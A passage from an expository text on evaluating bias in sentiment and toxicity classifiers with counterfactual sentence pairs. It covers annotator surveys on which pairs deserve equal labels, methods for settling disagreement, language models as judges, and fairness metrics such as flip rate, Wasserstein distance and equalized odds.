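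For their main survey they made 720 pairs, 240 with each method, though for word replacement they went back to the list of 50 terms. A third of the pairs swapped men and women, a third Black and white people, and a third Christians and Muslims. Nine workers judged each pair. The question was whether, without further context, it would be unfair or acceptable for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Workers chose one of four answers:

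- Deleting only one of the comments would be unfair.
- Deleting comment (a) would be more justifiable.
- Deleting comment (b) would be more justifiable.
- Deleting either one without the other would be acceptable.

| Method | Answers calling unequal treatment unfair | Pairs on which the majority called it unfair | Answers that the rest of the content stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
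| Blanking and refilling | 85.2% | 96.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 78.4% |

Word replacement preserved content best but was only slightly better than the other methods on fairness. Dorner and colleagues suggest that it did not do better because it introduced factual errors, such as describing Barack Obama as white.

The majority votes make agreement look stronger than it was. In about 15% of the answers, the respondent accepted unequal treatment. If those answers had been spread randomly across the pairs, a majority of nine respondents would have called for equal treatment on 99.4% of the pairs. The actual figure was about 96%, so the dissent was concentrated on particular pairs.

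The selection of workers may also have raised agreement. Bots and people who misunderstood the task had spoiled the pilot surveys, so the researchers admitted only workers who gave the intended answer on nine of ten practice pairs. They used a practice pair only if at least eight of ten other workers had given that answer. The screening was reasonable, but it also kept out anyone who sincerely disagreed with the common view of those pairs.

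Agreement was lower on 500 pairs that the researchers drew at random from the whole pool. A majority of five workers wanted equal treatment for 78.8% of these pairs, and equal treatment was the choice in 70.9% of individual answers. The question differed slightly, asking what the average American would think. That probably explains little of the drop, since workers in the main survey answered both questions and the results differed by about one percentage point or less. A more likely reason is that the pool covers more groups and includes swaps from one kind of group to another.

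In one such pair, the original comment is "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" It reads as ordinary teasing. The altered version begins "You Hindus", which can sound like mockery, and workers often did not require equal treatment for such pairs. The two versions could also deserve different sentiment labels if the label records the writer's attitude to the people addressed.

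In their analysis, Dorner and colleagues merged the three answers that allow unequal treatment, which loses some information. Suppose most workers say that deleting the comment to the Hindus would be more justifiable, but a classifier flags only the comment to the boys. The classifier has flagged the wrong comment of the two, and a tester who has exempted the pair from the test will not notice the error.

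The survey question also combines two premises of the argument from label mismatch to bias. A worker might think one comment is somewhat more toxic than the other and still find it unfair to delete only one. A sentiment survey would be clearer if it told people what the label records and then asked whether the two sentences should get the same label. Dorner and colleagues warn that people may agree much less on tasks other than toxicity, and they recommend repeating such surveys as language and attitudes change.

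### A program that predicts the verdict

Paying people to judge all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a program to predict their judgments. The program was based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and took both comments as input together. In each of six rounds, the researchers picked 1,000 pairs for which the program's predictions were especially uncertain and had one worker guess how the average American would judge each pair. This produced 5,490 usable answers.

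On the 500 random pairs, the best version recognized 86.8% of the pairs that people want treated alike but only 46.6% of the exceptions. The average of these two figures, called balanced accuracy, is 66.7%, compared with 50% for always answering "alike". Its plain accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% it would have got by always answering "alike".

Suppose a tester applies this program to 1,000 pairs, of which 212 are exceptions, the same proportion as in the random sample. The program removes 99 exceptions and 104 sound pairs. The share of exceptions falls from 21% to 14%, but 113 remain, and a mismatch on any of them would not be evidence of bias.

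The workers' answers were part of the problem. From the pairs that both the worker and the program had judged "alike", the researchers chose the 500 on which the program was least sure and collected two more answers for each. Both new workers rejected the original answer on 47% of these pairs, which changed the majority verdict. One person's answer is therefore weak evidence about a doubtful pair, though the figure would be lower for ordinary pairs. Retraining on the corrected verdicts raised the share of exceptions that the program caught from 15.1% to 28.6% at the standard decision threshold.

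The researchers then trained toxicity classifiers with Garg and colleagues' penalty on score differences, using either all the pairs or only those the program had approved. Filtering gave no clear gain. On pairs that people wanted treated alike, the classifiers gave equal labels 97.4% of the time with filtering and 96.5% without, a difference within the margin of error. Balanced accuracy on toxicity was 85.9% either way. Most pairs in the pool were already sound, so even a perfect filter might have changed little.

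Filtering seemed to help more when the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. Balanced accuracy then averaged 79.3% with the filter and 71.1% without it, although the unfiltered results varied widely between runs. A filter like this can probably remove gross errors, but it is much less dependable on subtle cases like "You Hindus".

### The pairs that divide people

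In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied who disagrees about such pairs. They chose the 1,500 pairs with the most varied answers in the earlier toxicity survey, leaving out those whose two sentences did not match in meaning. They recruited 1,000 annotators to judge 20 pairs each, so every pair had at least ten judgments. The four possible answers stayed the same, but with shorter wording because the original seemed to confuse people.

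Only 140 of the 500 submissions in the first batch from one recruitment platform were acceptable. A stricter entry test raised the quality, but it slowed the work so much that the researchers dropped it.

The paper measures disagreement on a pair as 1 − Σp², where p is the share of annotators who chose each answer. This is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, will differ. The median was 0.198 in the earlier survey, the value for an eight-to-one split. In the new survey it was 0.558, close to the 0.56 for ten annotators split six, two and two. Even so, on the platform for which the paper reports raw answers, annotators called unequal treatment unfair in about 56% of them.

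The table compares the odds that different groups would accept unequal treatment. A figure below 1 means the group demanded equal treatment more often than its comparison group.

| Annotators | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
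| High school education | Bachelor's degree or more | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |

Older annotators were more likely to want equal treatment themselves, but less likely to think the average American would want it. The paper's discussion gives the opposite interpretation of the age figures, which conflicts with the definition in its table. Independents demanded equal treatment more often than supporters of either party. Annotators who had not finished high school had an even lower figure, 0.56 for their own opinions, but there were only about seven of them. Men and women did not differ significantly.

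These differences are modest. If 44% of younger annotators' answers accept unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.85 implies 40% for older annotators. From the same 44%, the ratio for education implies 38%. Gaps of four to six points can decide the outcome for a pair when opinion is almost evenly split, but not when four in five people agree.

Annotators were also less likely to accept unequal treatment for pairs about gender than for pairs about race (odds ratio 0.68). They disagreed most about pairs that crossed categories, such as a sentence about Catholics and its counterpart about women.

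### Personal opinions and guesses about others

Every annotator also guessed how the average American would answer. The guess matched the annotator's own opinion 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ annotators and 90% of the time among people over 67. For most people, then, the two answers were usually the same, but they differed on some pairs. In one pair, the original comment ends "God bless America" and the altered version ends "Allah bless America". Disagreement on this pair was 0.63 when annotators gave their own opinions and 0.14 when they guessed. A dataset of guesses would show near-consensus here, even though the annotators' own opinions were divided.

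Mohammad's short questionnaire on sentiment asks annotators what other people would think, to keep the annotators' private views out of the labels. A company that wants to know how the public will read a sentence needs roughly that information. But annotators can be wrong about the public, and a question about the average person tends to leave out readings that only a minority would notice. A tester who wants to know whether a swap changes a sentence's meaning for the group it mentions should ask members of that group what they themselves think.

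### Ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose a tester asks 20 annotators, 16 white and 4 Black, whether "She is a very articulate Black woman" and "She is a very articulate white woman" should get the same sentiment label, where the label records the writer's attitude to the woman. In this invented vote, eleven white annotators and one Black annotator want the same label. The other eight think the labels may differ, because the sentence about the Black woman can imply surprise. Two of three experts on discriminatory language also want the same label, because they consider the words praise and think condescension belongs in a separate category.

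| Rule | Support for the same label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the annotators | 12 of 20 | Same label |
| Same label if anyone asks for it | 12, and one is enough | Same label |
| No requirement if anyone objects | 12 of 20, with 8 objections | Labels may differ |
| Equal weight for each racial group | 47%, the average of 69% and 25% | Labels may differ |
| Jury of 12 with 2 Black members | About 7 of 12 | Same label |
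| Jury of 12 with 8 Black members | About 5 of 12 | Labels may differ |
| Experts only | 2 of 3 | Same label |
| Black annotators only | 1 of 4 | Labels may differ |

A majority vote is simple and gives each person an equal say, but it can override the group most likely to recognize a backhanded compliment.

Dorner and colleagues mention the option of requiring equal treatment whenever at least one participant thinks it necessary. This protects people when the majority has grown used to treating them worse, but it makes the verdict depend on panel size. In Agis Lerner and colleagues' survey, 8.5% of annotators wanted equal treatment for every pair they saw, often because they opposed all moderation. A random panel of ten has a 59% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of 20 has an 83% chance. Most panels of either size would therefore require equal treatment regardless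 of the sentences. If one objection could instead remove the requirement, a single careless annotator could excuse any mismatch.

Giving each group equal weight stops a large group from deciding every label. Agis Lerner and colleagues tried a version of this by training a separate model on each demographic group's guesses about the average American and letting the models vote. They divided annotators into 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The voting models predicted the answers of 9 combinations significantly better than a single model trained on everyone's answers, and none significantly worse. But well-represented groups gained too. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.0% to 68.4% for white annotators and from 56.5% to 60.5% for others. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining several models, which often improves accuracy whatever their weights.

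Weighting groups equally also gives a few people great influence. In the invented example, if one more Black annotator had wanted the same label, the average would have risen from 47% to 59% and reversed the verdict. The tester must also decide which groups to count, since weighting by age or religion could give a different result.

Jury learning, which Dorner and colleagues also mention, lets a developer choose the make-up of a panel and uses a model to predict how its members would vote. With the invented votes, the verdict changes once Black jurors make up more than 43% of the panel. The advantage over a majority vote is that others can see and challenge the choice of panel.

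For serious uses, Dorner and colleagues recommend asking experts and the people a system affects, since their own workers were neither. They expect such people to disagree less, but they did not test this. It may also be unclear who is affected. A Black reader who hears condescension in the sentence may want to allow a classifier to label it less positively. But if the sentence comes from a reference letter, the Black applicant it describes could lose a job because of that label, and may want the letter to count as praise even if they hear the condescension too.

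A tester can leave disputed pairs undecided, and it is often better to report mismatches on them separately from mismatches on pairs that nearly everyone thinks should get the same label. A mismatch on "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" would then count heavily, while a mismatch on the "articulate" pair would be a reason to look more closely.

### Deciding by a stated principle

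Instead of voting on the answers, researchers can state a value and derive the answers from it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) did this for several tests of language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. In one test, the model chooses the more harmful of two phrases, such as a joke that Africans take out loans to buy food and the same joke about Europeans. The expected answer is the joke about Africans, on the principle that an offensive remark does more harm if it reinforces a stereotype about a marginalized group.

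Readers who disagree with a test's principle can more easily reject its answers when the test states that principle. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32, including the Equity Evaluation Corpus, rest on the idea that models should treat groups identically. That idea is easy to defend for most of the corpus's short sentences, but it is still a judgment that the corpus's makers made for everyone else.

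A principle also needs exceptions. Wang and colleagues removed phrases that a program rated as very likely ironic, because swapping the group in an ironic remark sometimes made it more harmful. Anyone applying a similar principle to sentiment would also have to check individual sentences for exceptions.

### Language models as judges

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected judgments, from people or language models, about which sentiment pairs deserve the same label. Researchers have used models for similar decisions on other tasks, with mixed results.

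In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the test with the joke about loans. Half of its 2,000 questions pair an offensive phrase with its swapped version, and the other half pair two unrelated harmless sentences. Before answering, each model had to decide whether group membership was relevant. It was relevant in half the questions, but the share that models judged relevant ranged from 33% to 100%. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it made models express this decision as a choice between the philosophical terms "liberty" and "difference". GLM-5.1 chose "difference" every time and still got 82% of the final answers right.

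The answers also changed when the researchers asked again, in most cases with an added request to avoid bias. On the offensive pairs, the share of answers in which GPT-5.6 Luna picked the expected phrase fell from 27% to an average of 12%, while GLM-5.1's share rose from 13% to 49%. A tester who relies on a model's verdicts should therefore check whether rewording the question changes them.

A model that agrees with people on most pairs may still miss the exceptions. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested three recent models on pairs of English sentences that differ in grammar, not in the group they mention. When choosing the better sentence, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they identified only 9% to 20% of the pairs on which people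 rejected the official answer, compared with 47% for a single person. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 such pairs. Dorner and colleagues' much older program also did well on typical pairs and poorly on exceptions.

The models' mistakes also favoured other language models. In English and French, some pairs had an official answer that people accepted but one model's ratings did not support. Other language models did 18.9 percentage points worse on these pairs than on the rest, so removing them would have made the test easier. Similarly, in a test for bias, if the judge and the classifier have both learned to associate "blind" with bad news, the judge may not require "My blind neighbour has a butterfly garden" to get the same label as the sentence about a tall neighbour, and the test would not count the classifier's mismatch.

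Models can also simulate jury members by answering as if they belonged to a given group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes how to check such answers by comparing them with the ratings that real members of the group gave the same texts. Its texts have ratings for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, but a researcher could make the same comparison for sentiment.

When a model decides which pairs deserve the same label, any check of its decisions should cover the pairs it rejects as well as those it accepts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model decided whether edited texts had kept their labels, and a human reviewer agreed on 49 of 50 online comments. However, the reviewer saw only edits that the model had accepted. Wrongly rejecting a pair exempts it from the bias test, which can hide a real mismatch. Having several people judge a random sample of the rejected pairs would show how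 often that happens.

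## Fairness metrics for paired sentences and for groups

The simplest way to summarize a classifier's outputs on a set of sentence pairs is to count label mismatches. A tester can also average the differences between scores, or check whether the classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another. These measures can give different results for the same classifier, partly because they rest on different assumptions about the correct labels. Comparing error rates requires a gold label for every sentence, while comparing the two sentences of a pair requires only the assumption that both have the same correct label, whatever that label is.

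### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus from 11 templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw my mom in the market". Each template has a blank for a person, which takes 60 values. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of sex and race (African American or European American), and the rest are ten pairs of phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Each emotional template also takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. This gives 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 emotional sentences, and the neutral templates add 240, for 8,640 in total.

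The corpus was a second test set in a 2018 competition on tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems. Each system predicted either the strength of one emotion or how positive the writer felt, as a score from 0 to 1. The organizers told the teams only that the extra sentences were of unknown origin, and explained their purpose after the competition. The systems combined word lists with the neural networks and statistical methods of the time, so the results are now of historical interest.

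Because the sentences have no gold labels, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared scores within pairs. For gender, they made 1,584 comparisons per system. They compared the paired phrases one by one, but for names they compared the average score over all the female names with the average over all the male names. For race, they compared averages over the two lists of names in 144 combinations of template and emotion word. They then applied a paired t-test, which computes

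t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference between the two scores, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of comparisons. A large t means that a system favours one group more consistently than chance would explain. Since they ran 438 tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001. The table shows how many systems gave significantly higher scores to each group.

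| Task | Women higher | Men higher | Neither gender | African American names higher | European American names higher | Neither race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive feeling | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Depending on the task, about 75% to 86% of the systems consistently scored one gender higher. Consistent differences by race were even more common and followed a stereotype, with most systems predicting more anger, fear and sadness for African American names and more joy for European American ones. But the differences were small. In the systems with a significant gender difference, they averaged no more than 0.03, and the largest difference for any one pair in any system was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say whether such differences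 matter in practice depends on the application.

The t-test checks whether score differences consistently favour one gender, so its results are little evidence about label mismatches. With 1,584 comparisons, the average difference needs to be only about a tenth of the standard deviation to be significant. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.02, a system would count as biased for scoring women 0.002 higher on average, although a difference that small would hardly ever change a label. A system whose scores often differed by 0.1 would pass if the differences favoured men as often as women.

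Among the anger systems in the competition that showed no significant gender difference, the two scores in a pair typically differed by about 0.04, sometimes higher for women and sometimes for men. Among those that consistently scored women higher, the typical difference was less than 0.02. Turning these scores into labels would probably have produced more mismatches for the systems that passed the significance test than for those that failed it. The same pattern held for fear, joy and sadness, but not for positive feeling. Many of the systems that passed had done badly on the ordinary tweets, which suggests that their scores were erratic.

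Whether a system is judged biased also depends on the number of sentences. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only the neutral templates, which give 44 comparisons, the number of systems with a significant gender difference in positive feeling fell from 31 to 5. The average differences were slightly larger than before, but with so few comparisons the test could detect only very consistent ones.

### A scheme for sorting the metrics

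Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found 26 metrics that compare a system's performance across groups. They showed that 22 of these are variations on three kinds of comparison. Each metric uses a scoring function to summarize the classifier's outputs on a set of sentences, such as an average score or an error rate. A comparison function then measures how far apart the summaries are, for example by subtracting them or taking their ratio.

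Suppose a classifier scores "I liked that Christian writer" at 0.9, the version with "Jewish" at 0.8 and the version with "Muslim" at 0.7. The summary is the score itself, and subtraction, ignoring the sign, gives these results:

| Comparison | What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Every two groups, averaged | 0.13 |
| Background | Each group with the average of all three | 0.07 |
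| Background | The Jewish and Muslim versions with the Christian one | 0.15 |
| Multi-group | All the groups at once, by the range from highest to lowest | 0.20 |

A pairwise comparison shows whether the groups differ from each other. A background comparison shows how each group fares against a standard, such as the overall average, a privileged group or the original sentence before editing. A multi-group comparison shows whether the characteristic, here religion, has any effect.

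Each comparison has a group version and a paired version. For two groups A and B and n pairs of sentences, they are

group: d(φ(S_A), φ(S_B))

paired: (1/n) Σ d(φ(x_A), φ(x_B))

where φ is the scoring function and d is the comparison function. S_A contains all the sentences about group A, while x_A is a single sentence about A and x_B is its counterpart about B. The group version summarizes first and compares afterwards, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The paired version compares first, and the differences then add up if d ignores their sign.

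The average score difference that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used is a pairwise comparison. For each sentence, it averages the scores of each group's versions and compares two groups' averages. Garg and colleagues' counterfactual token fairness gap is a background comparison, with the original comment as the background.

Czarnowska and colleagues point out that two influential metrics add up the groups' differences from the overall error rate without dividing by the number of groups, which can make scores misleading when tests have different numbers of groups. If every group differs by 0.02, a test with 3 age groups gives 0.06 and one with 13 disability groups gives 0.26, although disability has no greater effect than age. Ratios can also mislead when error rates are low. If a classifier mislabels 0.1% of positive sentences about one group and 0.3% about another, the second rate is three times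 the first, but the difference is two sentences in a thousand.

Their own tests show why a p-value can't be used to measure the size of an effect. Of the seven characteristics they tested on sentiment classifiers, nationality made the least difference on their metrics. Yet in the three-label classifier, its p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for race.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

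The Wasserstein distance extends the comparison from two scores to two sets of scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used it in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* to study what language models write. They had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and 1,000 of the same opening with "an accountant", then scored them all with Google's sentiment tool. The baker continuations were more positive, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13.

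The distance has a simple meaning. If S and S′ are scores drawn from the two sets, it equals the average of

|P(S > c) − P(S′ > c)|

over all decision thresholds c from 0 to 1. At each threshold, the tester takes the difference between the shares of the two sets that would get a positive label. Suppose two texts about a baker score 0.4 and 0.8, and two about an accountant score 0.2 and 0.7. With a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, or between 0.7 and 0.8, the shares differ by half. At other thresholds they are equal. The distance is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

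For a single counterfactual pair, the distance is the difference between the two scores. Sentences that score 0.31 and 0.35 get different labels only if the threshold lies between those numbers, as 4% of possible thresholds do. The score difference therefore measures how often the labels would differ if someone chose the threshold at random. It is useful when a developer doesn't know what threshold customers will set, but a customer who has set one may care more about the labels.

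Huang and colleagues define two metrics from the distance. Average individual fairness, a pairwise comparison, is the average distance between two versions of the same opening, taken over all the openings. Average group fairness, a background comparison, pools all the texts about one group and measures their distance from the texts about everyone. Both metrics are 0 for a perfectly even model. They don't need gold labels, but they rely on the sentiment tool that supplies the scores. If that tool scores the word "accountant" as negative, a language model that writes equally cheerful texts about accountants and another occupation will appear biased.

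Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed three metrics that also use scores. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial celebrities. Score sensitivity is the average change in score when a given name replaces the pronoun. Score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores over all the names, and score range is the difference between the highest and lowest of those scores. In the scheme, score sensitivity is a background comparison and the other two are multi-group comparisons.

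The score range averaged 0.36 to 0.42 for a sentiment model and 0.10 to 0.12 for a toxicity model. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names, but part of the difference comes from the models' scales. Sentiment scores run from −1 to +1 and toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, so the ranges cover about 20% and 11% of their scales.

Their fourth metric, label distance, uses labels and falls outside Czarnowska and colleagues' scheme. For a toxicity classifier, let T be the set of comments labeled toxic in their original form and T′ the set labeled toxic after a change of name. The label distance is

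1 − |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

averaged over the names. Suppose a classifier labels 10 of 1,000 comments toxic, and 8 after the change, with 7 comments in both sets. Together the sets contain 11 comments, so the distance is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36. Only four labels have changed, so the flip rate is 0.4%. The flip rate is low because nearly all the comments are harmless under either name, whereas label distance ignores those. For the real toxicity model, it was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold.

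All the paired metrics that fit the scheme use the classifier's probabilities, while 13 of the 16 group metrics use its labels. The scheme therefore contains no plain flip rate, even though the usual rule for detecting bias compares labels. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting at least one metric of each kind. Comparing labels identifies the differences a user would notice, and comparing probabilities also catches those too small to change a label.

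Metrics for paired sentences and metrics for groups can give opposite impressions. *FairnessNLP*, a student project by Eaton, Ko and Tang (2021), tried several remedies for gender bias on a small sentiment model. One combination reduced the average Wasserstein distance between sentences with male and female names from 0.079 to 0, but on a different set of sentences, the number of label mismatches rose from 63 to 98. The change of sentences may explain part of the contrast, but reporting only the Wasserstein distance would have made the remedy look like a complete success.

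### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Group fairness requires that a statistic be equal across groups. One version, demographic parity, requires a classifier to give each group the positive label equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Ŷ is the classifier's label, with 1 for positive, and A is the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different requirement called equalized odds, which takes the correct label Y into account:

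P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this means the groups have equal true positive rates, so the classifier recognizes the same share of positive texts about each group. For y = 0, it means the groups have equal false positive rates, so the classifier labels the same share of non-positive texts about each group as positive. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that covers only the true positive rates.

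Demographic parity needs no gold labels, but it makes sense only if the texts about each group are positive equally often. Suppose 60% of the reviews of films about women are positive, and 40% of the reviews of films about men. A classifier that labels every review correctly then violates parity by 20 percentage points. A classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for both groups meets equalized odds, but labels 58% of the reviews of films about women positive and 42% of the reviews of films about men. Hardt and colleagues add that a decision-maker can meet parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is chosen.

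A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but the metric depends on the gold labels. In lending, one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, the correct label is whether the borrower eventually repaid. In sentiment classification, it is usually a vote among annotators, so a classifier that copies their prejudices satisfies equalized odds. Template sentences avoid part of this problem if all versions of a template share a gold label. Demographic parity is then also reasonable to require, because the share of positive sentences is the same for each group. But using a shared label assumes that the identity term never changes the correct label.

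Looking at positive and negative sentences separately can show where a problem lies. In Czarnowska and colleagues' tests, for instance, the problem with "cis" came entirely from positive sentences. The false positive rate for that group was no different from the overall rate, so a tester who looked only at false positives would have missed the problem.

When there are several labels or groups, the tester must also decide how to combine the differences. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) shows that this choice can determine which of two models looks fairer. Suppose one model's true positive rates differ between two groups by 2, 2 and 14 points for the positive, neutral and negative labels, and another's differ by 8 points for every label. The first model has the smaller average difference (6 points against 8) but the larger maximum (14 against 8). The average suits a tester who cares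 about the total amount of unequal error, while the maximum suits one who wants to avoid a large difference on any label.

Group metrics can also cover the people who write the texts, if the tester knows who they are. A tester can't usually create a counterfactual pair for a writer's identity by changing one word, but can compare error rates on texts by different groups of writers. However, this comparison doesn't reveal why the error rates differ. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, one of which may seem fair and the other unfair, can produce exactly the same statistics.

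### Many mismatches with equal error rates

Suppose a classifier labels four pairs of sentences, and all eight sentences should be positive.

| Sentence | "Aunt" | "Uncle" | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My … cooked a wonderful meal | Positive | Negative | No |
| My … gave a brilliant speech | Negative | Positive | No |
| I'm so glad my … came | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Talking to my … was a joy | Positive | Positive | Yes |

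Half the pairs mismatch, but the true positive rate is 3/4 for both aunts and uncles, so the classifier meets equal opportunity. If it also classifies negative sentences equally accurately for both groups, it meets equalized odds.

The arithmetic is the same for any number of pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which the classifier gets only the aunt's sentence right, and c the number in which it gets only the uncle's right. For n pairs of positive sentences and a classifier with two labels,

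flip rate = (b + c) / n

difference in true positive rates = (b − c) / n

The difference in rates is never larger than the flip rate, and the two are equal only if all the mismatches go against the same group. In the table, b and c are both 1, so the mismatches cancel out.

Equal rates don't show whether this classifier is biased. It mislabeled a sentence about a man's cooking and one about a woman's speech. If it did so because of stereotypes about kitchens and public speaking, it has two gender biases that offset each other in the rates. The two mistakes could also be accidents. Four pairs are too few to tell, but with many sentences about cooking and many about speeches, a tester could compute the rates for each topic.

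Large numbers of mismatches cancel out in real models as well. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, asked six language models whether 8,243 statements by public figures were true or false, a different task from sentiment classification. They changed only the speaker's job title, for example from "Assemblyman" to "Assemblywoman". The models, which were small or fairly old, changed their verdicts on 6.5% to 23.6% of the statements. But the largest difference in equalized odds between men and women in any model was 2.81 percentage points.

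Changing the speaker's gender flipped 23.6% of the verdicts from Llama-3.2 3B, the least stable model, but the net effect was at most 2.81 points. So at least 10.4% of the statements must have flipped in each direction. Chalehchaleh and colleagues treat such instability and a consistent tilt as two forms of gender bias. Five of the six models had a statistically significant tilt, though the effects were small. Calling the instability gender bias is harder to justify, because a model that gives varying answers to the same question will change some verdicts even when nothing about the speaker changes.

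### No mismatches with unequal error rates

The opposite can happen when a classifier ignores identity terms. Suppose a developer hides words such as "pensioner" and "teenager" from a sentiment classifier, and a tester runs it on 20 positive posts, ten about pensioners and ten about teenagers. Posts about pensioners tend to use familiar praise such as "lovely". Posts about teenagers more often use slang, as in "she ate that solo", meaning she performed it superbly. The classifier gets 9 of the 10 posts about pensioners right but only 6 of the 10 about teenagers.

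| Posts | Correct as written | Correct after swapping the group | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| About pensioners | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| About teenagers | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 |

Swapping the groups changes no labels, because the classifier's input doesn't include the swapped words. The pensioner and teenager versions of the 20 posts each get 15 correct labels. A paired test therefore shows no difference, even though the true positive rates for the two groups are 90% and 60% on the original posts.

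If a company uses the classifier to find out what people think of its teenage performers, it will underestimate their popularity. The slang causes this error, not the identity term, so the right remedy is to train the classifier on the slang. Some of the difference might also be unavoidable, for instance if the posts about teenagers were so ambiguous that people misread them too.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, produced this result with real data, though not for sentiment. They trained a simple classifier to guess people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. The classifier gives each word a weight, and they set the weights of gendered words such as "she" to zero. The difference in true positive rates between biographies and their gender-swapped versions then became exactly zero for every occupation. The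 rates for the real biographies of men and women still differed for most occupations, because other words in them were also related to gender.

The two approaches can give opposite results about which group is worse off. Chen and colleagues also tested a toxicity classifier based on BERT. Its detection rate was 2.8 percentage points lower for toxic comments about women than for those about men. But when they swapped the gender in the same comments, the rate was 2.3 points higher for the female versions. One possible explanation is that toxic comments about women more often used wording that the classifier missed, while female words themselves made it more likely to label a comment toxic.

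| Training method | Real comments, women minus men | Swapped comments, female minus male version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| Swapped examples added | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Comments from the rarer groups repeated | +2.2 | +5.2 |
| Swapped examples added and comments reweighted | +0.6 | +1.1 |

The table gives differences in the share of toxic comments caught, in percentage points. Adding gender-swapped examples to the training data nearly removed the difference within pairs but hardly changed the difference between real comments. Repeating comments to balance the groups more than doubled the difference within pairs. Combining the two approaches reduced both differences. The figures are averages over five training runs whose results varied noticeably, so small differences in the table mean little. Chen and colleagues note that researchers usually test a remedy with the type of metric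 it was built to improve, which makes side effects like these easy to miss.

### What recent tests of language models measure

Recent studies of language models increasingly report several metrics, though few of them concern sentiment labels. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) covers 18 models that grade the work of call-centre staff from transcripts. It reports one metric based on labels (the flip rate) and one based on numbers (the average difference in scores), much as Czarnowska and colleagues advised.

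Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases and changed details such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age. They measured inconsistency, bias and unequal accuracy separately. Inconsistency is how often the model's sentence changes. Bias is a consistent shift in one direction, estimated by comparing each case only with altered versions of itself. Unequal accuracy is a difference in how far the model's sentences are from those of the real judges. More inconsistent models tended to show less bias, so ranking the models by inconsistency alone could have nearly reversed their order by bias.

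A hypothetical case from the same paper shows how comparing accuracy can miss a bias. Suppose the actual prison sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and a model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200. The model is off by 50 months in both cases, so it is equally accurate for both sexes, although it treats the woman far more harshly. A sentiment classifier could likewise be equally accurate for two groups but rate one too positively and the other too negatively. Equalized odds would reveal this bias because it compares the two kinds of mistake separately.

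Demographic parity also raises the question of which outcome is good. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a form of parity to questions about people, and the good outcome depends on the question. Being the answer is good for a group when the question is "who is wealthy?" and bad when it is "who stole merchandise?" In sentiment classification, a positive label is usually favourable, but not always. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention customer service systems that prioritize angry callers, where a caller whose anger goes unrecognized waits longer.

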